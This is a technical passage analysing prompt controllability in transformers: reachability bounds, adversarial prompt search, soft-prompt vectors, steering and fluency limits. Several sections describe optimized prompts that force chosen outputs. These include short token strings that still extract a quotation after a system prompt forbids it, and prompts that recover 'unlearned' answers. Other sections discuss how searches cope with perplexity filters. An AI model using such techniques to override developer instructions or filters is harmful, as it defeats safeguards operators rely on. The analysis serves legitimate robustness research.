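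Inside the model, a vector represents each token. A self-attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights, $W_q$, $W_{\text{key}}$ and $W_v$, which give the token a query, a key and a value. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

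$$Y^i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose a token's attention scores are 0 for each of eight imposed tokens and 1 for a single control token. The exponentials are 1 for each imposed token and about 2.72 for the control token, so the control token gets 2.72/10.72, or about 25%, of the attention.

The theorem needs limits on the scores and values that a control token can have. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ be the largest singular values of the three matrices, $M_u$ the length of the longest control vector, and $M_x$ the length of the longest imposed vector. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so no control token can get a score above

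$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\, \sigma_{\text{key}}\, M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

and no control token can have a value longer than $\sigma_v M_u$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the α-controllable set.)

The controller may use any vectors up to length $M_u$, even ones that correspond to no token. This makes the result stronger, because whatever is impossible with arbitrary vectors is also impossible with tokens. By the same reasoning, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) extends its limits on trained prompt vectors to ordinary prompts.

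### The theorem and its proof

Let $g_i$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the imposed tokens, and $S_i$ the same sum over the control tokens. The control tokens' share of the attention is $w = S_i/(g_i + S_i)$, and the output row is a mixture:

$$Y^i = w\,\bar{u} + (1-w)\, Y_x^{\max,i}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the weighted average of the control tokens' values, and $Y_x^{\max,i}$ is the output the imposed text would give without control tokens. The control tokens add their own values and shrink the contribution of the imposed text. They can't change the direction of that contribution, because the attention weights on the imposed tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar split for trained prefixes and reports that the attention pattern moves further from the original as the prefix gets longer.

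Each of the $k$ control tokens adds at most $e^\alpha$ to $S_i$, and $w$ grows with $S_i$, so

$$\|w\,\bar{u}\| \le \frac{k e^\alpha}{g_i + k e^\alpha}\, \sigma_v M_u$$

As $k$ increases, this limit levels off at $\sigma_v M_u$. (The paper's appendix gives the ceiling as 1, which is the ceiling for the share of attention.)

Now split each vector into a part along the target row and a part orthogonal to it, that is, at right angles to it. The output can equal the target only if the orthogonal parts cancel. At a share $w$, the imposed text leaves an orthogonal part of length $(1-w)\|Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\|$, and the control tokens can supply at most $w\,\sigma_v M_u$ against it. Cancellation therefore requires

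$$\|Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\| \le \frac{w}{1-w}\, \sigma_v M_u = \frac{S_i}{g_i}\, \sigma_v M_u \le \frac{k e^\alpha}{g_i}\, \sigma_v M_u$$

The target is unreachable if even one row violates this condition, which gives the theorem:

$$\|Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\| > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^\alpha\, \sigma_v M_u}{g_i}$$

The proof works only if the orthogonal part is measured row by row. The paper's notation suggests measuring it against the target matrix as a whole, but under that reading the theorem can rule out outputs that are in fact reachable. If the query and key weights are large, very short control vectors can halve one row of the output and shrink another by a third while adding almost nothing to either row directly. Each row keeps its direction, but the new matrix is not a multiple of the old one, so the old matrix has a part orthogonal to the new one. The threshold is close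 to zero because $M_u$ is, so the orthogonal part exceeds it.

### A case with small numbers

Let $\alpha = 1$, $\sigma_v M_u = 1$ and $g_i = 8$, as with eight imposed tokens that each score 0. Then $\gamma_i = e/8 \approx 0.34$. Suppose the imposed text alone gives an output whose component orthogonal to the target has length 0.9.

| Control tokens (k) | Largest share of attention | Most they can supply | Orthogonal part left to cancel | Threshold $k\gamma_i$ | Target excluded? |
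|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.34 | yes |
| 2 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.68 | yes |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.02 | no |

One or two control tokens can't reach the target, whatever vectors the controller picks. The theorem doesn't rule out reaching it with three, but it doesn't prove that three are enough.

The theorem does not rule out some targets that its proof could, because it uses only the target's direction, not its length. Suppose the imposed text contributes nothing along the target. Three control tokens can supply a vector of length 0.50, of which a component of length 0.45 must cancel the orthogonal part. By Pythagoras' theorem, this leaves at most 0.24 along the target. Three control tokens therefore cannot reach a target of length 0.5 in the same direction, and the same calculation shows that reaching it takes at least five.

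If the imposed tokens have higher scores and $g_i$ doubles to 16, $\gamma_i$ falls to 0.17, and the theorem then excludes the target for up to five control tokens. A larger $g_i$ makes the target harder to reach because it means more competition for attention. Under the theorem's inequality, a lower threshold excludes more outputs, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that it "may make reachability easier".

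The theorem shows only that the set of outputs it proves unreachable shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Bhargava and colleagues infer from the factor $k$ that the full set of unreachable outputs shrinks too, and Nosrati and colleagues repeat this in their survey.

### Larger weights and longer vectors

The bound depends exponentially on $\alpha$, so it weakens very quickly as the weights grow. Take $\sigma_q = \sigma_{\text{key}} = 3$, vectors of length 10 and $d_{\text{key}} = 64$. Then

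$$\alpha = \frac{3 \times 3 \times 10 \times 10}{8} = 112.5$$

and $e^\alpha$ is about $7 \times 10^{48}$. With $g_i = 8$, the threshold for a single control token is about $9 \times 10^{47}$ times $\sigma_v M_u$. The orthogonal part can never be longer than $\sigma_v M_x$, which here equals $\sigma_v M_u$, so the theorem excludes nothing.

The bound could rule out an output only if $g_i$ were larger than $k e^\alpha$. With one control token and 1,000 imposed tokens, at least one imposed token would need a score above 105.6, which is close to the highest score that vectors of this length could have.

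If the control vectors may be as long as the $m$ imposed ones, $g_i$ is at most $m e^\alpha$ and the threshold is at least $(k/m)\,\sigma_v M_u$. The theorem therefore excludes nothing once there are as many control tokens as imposed tokens. When there are fewer, counting already shows that almost every target matrix is unreachable, because the controller sets $k \times d$ numbers and the target has $m \times d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The theorem is more informative about a single row, such as the last one, where this count rules nothing out.

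The bound is weak partly because $\alpha$ is calculated for a worst case that is not always attainable, in which a control token's key points exactly along the query and both vectors lie in the directions their matrices stretch most. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the bound is tight if each matrix stretches all directions equally, but the query and the key must still point the same way. A control vector also has to attract attention through its key and cancel the orthogonal part through its value, and the best vector for one purpose may be poor for the other.

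In the first layer of a real model, the controller can supply only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. A program can therefore get a tighter bound by computing each vector's actual score and using the highest in place of $\alpha$. If scores depend on position, the program has to repeat this for each position.

Even an exact bound might exclude little, because single tokens can attract a lot of attention in trained models. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that each query gives in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median gap was about 2 at initialization and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 after training. At a gap of 17, one token with the highest score outweighs 24 million tokens with the lowest. However, high attention doesn't always mean high influence, because trained models often concentrate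 attention on the first token of the context, and such attention sinks carry little information.

### From an exact vector to a next token

The theorem's target is an exact vector, but most controllers need far less. To force a particular next token, a controller only needs to reach a vector that gives that token the highest score.

The same proof can be adapted to this goal for a toy model in which the output row of a single attention layer directly determines the token scores. Let $e_y$ and $e_z$ be the last-layer weight vectors of the target token $y$ and a competitor $z$, and suppose $z$ leads by $G$ when there are no control tokens. At a share $w$, the imposed text still gives $z$ a lead of $(1-w)G$, and the control tokens can offset at most $w\,\|e_y - e_z\|\,\sigma_v M_u$. So $y$ can't overtake $z$ if

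$$G > k\gamma_i\, \|e_y - e_z\|$$

With $\gamma_i = 0.34$, a distance of 2 between the weight vectors and a lead of 1.5, one or two control tokens can't make $y$ the most likely token. Three might, unless some other token ends up more likely than $y$.

Real language models differ from this toy model even in their first layer:

- **Masking.** In the theorem, every imposed token attends to the whole context, but in a GPT-style model each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The last row is unaffected. For earlier rows, $g_i$ should include only the tokens that row can see, which makes it smaller and the theorem weaker. If the control tokens come after the imposed text, the next token depends on a row that the theorem doesn't cover.
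- **Several heads.** A layer usually runs many attention heads in parallel and adds up their results. A vector that one head can't produce may still be reachable as a sum.
- **Residual connections.** These add a token's own vector to the output of attention. For an exact target, this only shifts the target by a known amount. For a next token it matters more, because control tokens can't dilute the lead that the added vector gives to a competitor. In a single-layer model, a large enough lead of this kind would withstand any number of control tokens.
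- **Nonlinear layers.** After attention, a further network transforms each vector separately. Several different vectors may give the same result, so excluding one of them doesn't exclude that result.

### The imposed text after the first layer

From the second layer on, the rows for the imposed text already contain information from the control tokens. Both $g_i$ and $Y_x^{\max,i}$ therefore depend on the control tokens, and the imposed text alone is not enough to calculate them. Bhargava and colleagues leave the analysis of multiple layers as an open problem.

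Xiang calls this indirect route relay and studies it in a simple model that has an exact solution. In this model, every token attends equally to itself and everything before it, and two prompts differ by one unit at each of their positions. Suppose both prompts have ten tokens and the same 100 tokens follow. With the strength of each layer set to 1, the difference at the last token is $10/110 \approx 0.09$ after one layer. After two layers it is

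$$\frac{10}{110}\left(2 + \sum_{j=1}^{100} \frac{1}{10+j}\right) \approx 0.40$$

The 2 comes from attending directly to the prompt in both layers, and the sum comes from attending to later tokens that had already picked up the difference. This relay accounts for just over half of the total. A bound derived by treating the 100 tokens as fixed in the second layer would omit the relay, and could wrongly rule out reachable outputs.

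### Lipschitz constants

Lipschitz constants are one way to follow a change through several layers. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs are unbounded, so later bounds restrict the inputs to a limited region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that these bounds grow with sequence length and the size of the vectors.

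*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives a bound of the form $C\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens, where $C$ depends on the weights and the maximum vector length. On ordinary text, the constants measured in attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 grew only like $n^{1/4}$, but specially constructed inputs reached the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the constant by about 3 at the $n^{1/4}$ rate and by 10 at the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. The higher rate is the relevant one for bounding what prompts can do, because a controller may look for such unusual inputs.

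*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound from how attention is spread over the tokens, but again only for separate attention blocks. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) applies Lipschitz bounds to trained prompts, and it also requires the inputs to stay within a fixed distance of zero.

These Lipschitz constants describe small changes well, but swapping one token for another is usually a large change. If all vectors have length at most $M$, a swap can move the input by up to $2M$, so a Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds the change in an output row by $2ML$. But each output row is an average of value vectors no longer than $\sigma_v M$, so it can never move by more than $2\sigma_v M$. Any $L$ that holds for all such inputs is at least $\sigma_v$, so for the largest swaps the Lipschitz bound is never tighter than $2\sigma_v M$.

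The constants multiply across layers, so if each of 12 layers has a constant of 10, the bound for the whole stack is $10^{12}$. Numerical methods that propagate bounds through the network can give a tighter bound than this product.

### Whole-network bounds on a prompt's influence

Xiang's main theorem covers a whole transformer, including residual connections, normalization and nonlinear layers. It compares two prompts of at most $P$ tokens that are followed by the same $t$ tokens of text. In the terms used so far, the prompts are control inputs and the shared text is the imposed state. If $\delta_L(t)$ is the distance between the final-layer vectors at the last of these tokens, then in a model with $L$ layers

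$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The factor $P/t$ reflects dilution, since a prompt of fixed length makes up less of the context as the context grows. The logarithms account for relay, and the simple model with equal attention shows that they can't be removed. The constant $C_L$ depends on the weights and can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Normalization gives every vector entering attention the same length, so the scores have a fixed upper limit, much like $\alpha$. The proof uses this and also assumes that vectors don't come too close to zero before normalization. Xiang checked this assumption on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, but not for arbitrary text.

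The theorem also limits how much the next-token probabilities can differ between the two prompts. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be this limit in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens. If one prompt gives its top token a lead of more than $2\varepsilon_t$ over the runner-up, no other prompt of up to $P$ tokens can put a different token first. After enough imposed text, short prompts would then be unable to change the most likely next token wherever it has a clear lead.

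For trained models, the bound becomes informative only at lengths far beyond any real context. Xiang notes that $t$ must be much larger than $P e^\Delta$, where $P$ is the prompt length and $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For a ten-token prompt and a gap of 17, $P e^\Delta$ is about 240 million tokens. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the gap was at least 69, which raises this to about $10^{31}$. The theorem therefore describes what happens as $t$ grows very large, but rules nothing out at practical lengths.

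Xiang's measurements show influence fading at practical lengths. In trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference between two prompts shrank roughly like $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$ beyond the first layers. At these rates, going from 16 to 1,024 tokens of shared text reduces the difference to between 5% and 10% of its size at 16 tokens. It shrank more slowly in the same architectures with random weights. But the prompts were ordinary sentences that differed by a word, a paraphrase, a translation or their whole content. A search algorithm might find a prompt whose influence lasts much longer, so we can't infer from these rates what the best ten-token prompt can do.

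*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves two other results for transformers with any number of layers. The first covers prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's, for instance as its square root. Once the answer is long enough, adding such a prompt hardly changes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The prompt can still strongly affect the first few tokens. If it raises the log-probability of the first ten tokens by 5 each, which makes each about 150 times more likely, the average over a 1,000-token answer rises by only 0.05.

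The second result concerns prompts much longer than both the query and the answer. If such a prompt makes the model give a certain answer to one query, it makes the model give that answer with almost the same probability to every other query of the same length that ends in the same token. The single-layer formula shows the same tendency, since the imposed text contributes almost nothing when $w$ is close to 1. A long enough prompt can therefore override the imposed text, but a developer who wants replies to depend on the user's question would lose control. Yu and colleagues prove that the critical lengths exist but don't calculate them, so we can't tell from their theorems whether 1,000 or a billion tokens would be long enough for a given model.

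Counting the possible outputs gives a limit on control without tracking influence through the layers. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, show that prompts of $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each can produce at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ different outputs, where $r$ limits the size of the vectors and $\varepsilon$ is the model's numerical precision. This limit holds at any depth, but it doesn't rule out any token as the next one, because even for one vector with a few hundred entries it is far larger than the number of tokens in a vocabulary.

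Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt, within a length limit tied to the answer's length, makes a transformer give a chosen answer, even for one query and greedy decoding. Their proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical conditions, to this question. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any test that is always fast must therefore be wrong or undecided in some cases. The proof relies on specially constructed transformers, so it leaves open whether trained models have some structure that would make a fast, exact test possible.

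## How long a prompt is needed to force a long output

In most cases, a few control tokens can force the next token in ordinary text, but a developer or an attacker usually wants to force a whole passage. For long outputs, a counting argument gives a lower limit on prompt length that holds for every model.

### The counting bound

Under greedy decoding, a prompt and an imposed state together lead to exactly one output of $r$ tokens. There are $|\mathcal{V}|^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens, so from a given imposed state they reach at most $|\mathcal{V}|^k$ outputs. Since there are $|\mathcal{V}|^r$ strings of $r$ tokens, the reachable share is at most

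$$\frac{|\mathcal{V}|^k}{|\mathcal{V}|^r} = |\mathcal{V}|^{k-r}$$

Allowing shorter prompts hardly changes the count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $k = 10$ and $r = 12$, the share of reachable strings is at most $50{,}000^{-2}$, or about 4 in 10 billion. On a dataset of random 12-token strings, every model therefore has an $\epsilon(10)$ of practically 1. Even prompts one token shorter than the target reach at most one string in 50,000.

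Sampling with a probability threshold $\theta$ loosens the bound only slightly, to $|\mathcal{V}|^{k-r}/\theta$, because each prompt can then reach up to $1/\theta$ outputs. With $\theta = 0.01$, 10-token prompts reach at most 4 in 100 million 12-token strings.

The bound is much stricter when the same prompt has to work with several imposed states. If each of $n$ imposed states has its own target of $r$ tokens, the $n$ outputs together amount to one string of $nr$ tokens, so a prompt of $k$ tokens can produce at most a share $|\mathcal{V}|^{k-nr}$ of the possible combinations. A company that wanted one system prompt to force arbitrary 12-token replies to 100 known messages would generally need it to be about 1,200 tokens long.

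Almost all of the strings in this count are gibberish, and we can't tell from the bound which ones a model can produce. A model could produce every sensible string and still be unable to produce most of the gibberish.

### Copying as an upper limit

If an instruction of $c$ tokens, such as "Repeat the following text", makes the model copy whatever comes next, then every string of $r$ tokens is reachable with a prompt of $r + c$ tokens. By the counting bound, at most about one in 50,000 of these strings can be reached with a prompt shorter than $r$ tokens. For nearly every string, the shortest prompt therefore has between $r$ and $r + c$ tokens.

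The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) relates shortest-prompt measurements to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The same two limits apply there, because a program can simply contain the string, and most strings have no program that is much shorter. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because none can tell for every program whether it will finish. But one could in principle find the shortest prompt by running every prompt of up to $r + c$ tokens for $r$ steps.

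Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, state that models that are good at repeating will output any string on request, but they don't measure this. There are at least three likely exceptions:

- Land and Bartolo found tokens that models almost never produce, even after repetitive prompts. If 1% of a vocabulary is like this, a random string of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Ordinary text rarely does.
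- The context has to hold the string twice, once in the prompt and once in the output, so the string can take up at most half of the window.
- Imposed text may contain a conflicting request that stops the model from copying.

Copying also requires the controller to have the text already, which limits what it means for safety.

### Memorized and predictable passages

A memorized passage can need a much shorter prompt because its content is already in the weights and the prompt only has to identify it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, enough to give each of a million memorized passages its own prompt, however long the passages are. A short prompt can also be enough for predictable text, since many of its tokens follow from the earlier ones, and for text that follows a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of asking a chat model to count from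 1 to 1000.

They measure this with the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the target and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding. A passage from the training data counts as memorized under this definition if the ratio is above 1.

The search for $x^*$ starts with five random tokens and runs greedy coordinate gradient for up to 200 steps. If this produces the target, the search repeats with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. The search may miss shorter prompts, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

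They tested Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, on four kinds of text:

- **Famous quotations.** Almost half had a prompt shorter than the quotation.
- **Wikipedia sentences from the training data.** Some had a shorter prompt, and these were sentences that appear many times on the internet.
- **News sentences published after training.** None had a shorter prompt.
- **100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens.** None had a shorter prompt, and the same was true for other model sizes.

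Among four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones could produce more of the quotations from shorter prompts.

The counting bound already almost guarantees the result for random strings. Each string has at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being forced by a prompt shorter than itself, so the chance that any of the 100 is forced by one is at most about 0.2%. The test is a useful check on the search, but we learn nothing about the model from it.

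The result for news sentences is more informative, because there are enough much shorter prompts to give each sentence its own. Suppose each token of a 12-token sentence carries 5 bits on average, given the tokens before it. The sentence then carries 60 bits, enough to distinguish it from about $10^{18}$ equally plausible sentences. A prompt token can carry up to $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so four prompt tokens would be enough. But the search never found a prompt shorter than the sentence. Either such prompts don't exist, because the model wasn't trained to expand short prompts into sentences like these, or the search missed them.

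Schwarzschild and colleagues also write that their search can elicit any output, including random strings, when the prompt doesn't have to be shorter than the target. They don't report how long those prompts were. If the claim is right, the failures with random next tokens in Falcon-7b may be largely due to the ten-token limit and the imposed passage.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticizes the ratio because some short prompts already contain part of the target. For the 12-token opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, Schwarzschild and colleagues report the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!", which includes the target's first words. This overlap weakens the ratio of 3 as evidence of memorization but doesn't affect reachability, since the four control tokens still produce all twelve target tokens.

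The same paper notes that Schwarzschild and colleagues' code uses teacher forcing. At each step, the code gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the target and checks whether the next one ranks first. If every token ranks first, greedy decoding produces the same string, apart from small numerical differences. The difference between teacher forcing and greedy decoding matters much more in experiments that tolerate some errors.

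A memorized passage can remain reachable even when the imposed state includes an instruction not to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and found two extra tokens that made it give a particular 16-word quotation. After they added a system prompt telling the model not to give famous quotes, nearly the same number of tokens was enough.

Further training may not remove the passage either. The researchers trained Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers still produced a considerable share of them.

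### What a random output costs in tokens

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many control tokens it takes to force random outputs from Pythia-70m, a very small model. Each trial began with a context of 40 random tokens. A search then replaced these tokens one at a time from the start, trying the whole vocabulary at each position.

| Random tokens to force | Control tokens for a 50% success rate | Control tokens per output token |
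|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

The first row is close to the result for Falcon-7b, where up to ten control tokens reached 46% of random next tokens, although the models, contexts and searches differed.

Fort summarizes the three results as about 8 control tokens per output token. This figure is an average weighted by the squares of the errors, so the least certain estimate counts most. The usual weighting, by the inverse squares of the errors, gives about 11.

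Both figures are far above what copying requires, which is about one control token per output token plus the instruction. The search probably accounts for much of the difference, because it never revises a token and would find a prompt that uses copying only by luck. A very small model may also be worse at copying. The model therefore probably requires fewer than the 8 or 11 tokens this search needed.

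### Vectors in place of tokens

A controller who can feed vectors into the model has far more options at each position. There are infinitely many vectors with real-number entries, so the counting bound doesn't apply to them. Computers store the entries with limited precision, which brings back a bound, but a much weaker one. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate that a vector with $d$ entries of $b$ bits each can determine at most

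$$L \leq \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 entries of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 3,860 tokens from a single vector. By the same reasoning, a single prompt token can determine only one arbitrary token.

To see how much of this capacity models can use, Kuratov and colleagues placed one trainable vector in front of a text and left the model's weights unchanged. For each text, they adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict every token. Fort ran a similar test with random tokens, adding a trainable vector to the first token's input vector and adjusting it for 300 steps. The table gives the number of output tokens that one vector could control. Fort's results are in the first column of numbers, and Kuratov and colleagues' results are in the other two.

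| Model | Random tokens | Random words | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24 | – | – |
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 105 | 141 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 460 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 792 | 1,568 |

The two sets of results agree fairly well for the Pythia models, given the different targets and the much longer optimization in the second set. (Fort's text gives 119 for Pythia-1.4B, from a fit to fewer experiments.)

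Neither measure guarantees an exact copy. Kuratov and colleagues require more than 99% of the tokens to be right under teacher forcing, so a 1,568-token text may contain up to 15 errors. When the model generates freely, the first error can cause errors in everything after it. Fort's number is the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. Fort describes this rate in the paper's text as the success rate of whole attacks, but in the captions of the curves as the share of target tokens that were correct. If the captions are right, half the tokens were wrong at the lengths in the table.

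Novels allow longer outputs than random words because each of their tokens carries less information. A vector's capacity in bits for Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the same for both, about 4,870 for novels and 4,540 for random words. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector can reproduce a text perfectly if the model would need fewer bits than this capacity to encode the text without the vector. If the text needs more, the vector reduces the number of bits by roughly its capacity. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as the novels, so memorization doesn't explain the difference between novels and random words. This is good evidence that the control needed for a passage depends on how improbable the passage is under the model, not on its length as such.

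The models used only a small part of what a vector can store. Llama-3.1-8B used 4,870 of the 65,536 bits available, or about 7%. Fort found that Pythia models needed 15 to 25 bits of vector input for each bit of output. The token search needed about 8 to 11, so tokens are more efficient per bit, although each token carries far fewer bits than a vector. A vector also takes up slightly more storage than the text it reproduces, so it doesn't compress the text in the usual sense.

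Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced texts of 7,168 tokens. Fort used a single vector to force a different target after each of up to eight contexts, and the length of each target was roughly inversely proportional to the number of contexts, as a counting argument would suggest.

Inserting text between the vector and the output had surprisingly little effect. In Pythia-70m, up to 100 random tokens made no visible difference. After about 2,000, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens, a third of the original number. Xiang found that the influence of ordinary prompts fades considerably over similar distances. The two studies measured different things, but Fort's result supports the suspicion that the influence of an optimized input can last much longer than that of an ordinary one.

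### Internal states that no prompt produces

Steering vectors can reach everything that prompts can, but almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered internal state. The proof by Mishra and colleagues covers vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another. A specially chosen vector could move one state exactly onto the state that another prompt produces, but the two would almost surely differ again at the next token.

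They also looked for matching prompts in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so no prompt of any length can match these steered states position by position.

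When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model behaved as it would have without steering.

To test whether a longer prompt could still produce the same states at later positions, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behavior in front of the original prompt. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often behaved much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. So a prompt can produce similar behavior through a different internal state.

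The proof treats activations as real numbers, but with 16-bit entries, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Prompts longer than about 3,860 tokens outnumber these values, so some of them must produce identical vectors at a given position, and a prompt might also match a steered vector there. Matching the states at every position would be much harder. Mishra and colleagues leave limited precision and near matches as open problems, although they found no match in a model reduced to 4-bit precision either.

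Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study the opposite direction, in which steering imitates a prompt. Consider a single attention head. Suppose an existing token has an attention weight of 1 (before normalization) and a value of 2, and an added prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they contribute as much as one token with a weight of 4 and a value of

$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 3 \times 6}{4} = 5$$

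Steering can give the existing token this weight and value if some change to its vector alters its attention score but not its value. The head's output is then exactly the same as with the added token.

The match assumes that all the other tokens' vectors stay fixed, and it is exact only for a certain set of queries. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from that set. In experiments, imitating a longer prompt generally made the match less accurate. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model.

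They also tested steering on four models and five tasks, with targets such as the format of a final answer. Steering only a short stretch of tokens, sometimes just one, often gave much of the control that steering every token did. Such targets require far less information than an exact passage, since choosing between two formats takes only one bit.

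## Whether fluent prompts reach as far as optimized strings

The search algorithms described so far could combine any tokens, and many of the prompts they found are gibberish. Developers usually want prompts that their colleagues can read and edit, and a service may block messages that don't look like ordinary text. Developers and service operators therefore both need to know which outputs fluent prompts can still reach.

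### Perplexity as a limit on prompts

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the tokens of a prompt $u$ the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, each based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL}(u) = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_k)^{-1/k}$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a product of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10, the same as if each had a probability of one in ten. Adding a limit $b$ to the definition that Bhargava and colleagues use gives the fluency-constrained reachable set:

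$$R_y^{k,b}(x_0) = \{y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ and } \text{PPL}(u) \le b \text{ leads from } x_0 \text{ to } y\}$$

This set is a subset of $R_y^k(x_0)$, so unrestricted prompts can reach every output that fluent prompts of the same length can. It is not yet known how many outputs the perplexity limit removes, or how many extra tokens would make them reachable again. The limit has a similar purpose to Soatto and colleagues' restriction to meaningful sentences, with the advantage that a program can compute perplexity.

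Perplexity is only a rough sign of fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several texts written by language models and finds that a repetitive one has one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed one that uses the word "carrot" in an unusual place has the highest. Short texts also tend to have high perplexity, because the model has little context for predicting their words. Human or automated ratings of naturalness could avoid some of these errors, but they can't be used in the counting argument below because they aren't probabilities.

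### Filters and penalties

A search can enforce the limit with a hard filter, which discards every candidate prompt whose perplexity is too high. Alternatively, it can add a penalty to its objective and minimize

$$-\log P(y \mid u, x_0) - \lambda \log P(u)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fluency. The penalty is easier to search with. Changing one token of a fluent sentence usually makes it less fluent, so a strict filter can block every path from one good prompt to another.

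However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final prompt is within the limit, and it can miss the best allowed prompt at every value of $\lambda$. Suppose there are only three prompts:

| Prompt | $-\log P(y \mid u, x_0)$ | $-\log P(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 |
| B | 7 | 26 |
| C | 11 | 20 |

A filter that limits the last column to 27 allows B and C and picks B. With the penalty, B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.67, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the search pick B.

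### How much choice a fluent prompt leaves

A prompt of $k$ tokens with perplexity at most $b$ has probability at least $b^{-k}$. The probabilities of all $k$-token sequences add up to one, so at most $b^k$ of them can have perplexity at most $b$. The table compares this bound with an unrestricted choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Perplexity limit | Bits of choice in ten tokens | Tokens needed for 156 bits |
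|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 47 |
| 100 | 66 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
| None | 156 | 10 |

At a perplexity limit of 10, a controller therefore needs nearly five times as many tokens to have the same number of alternatives.

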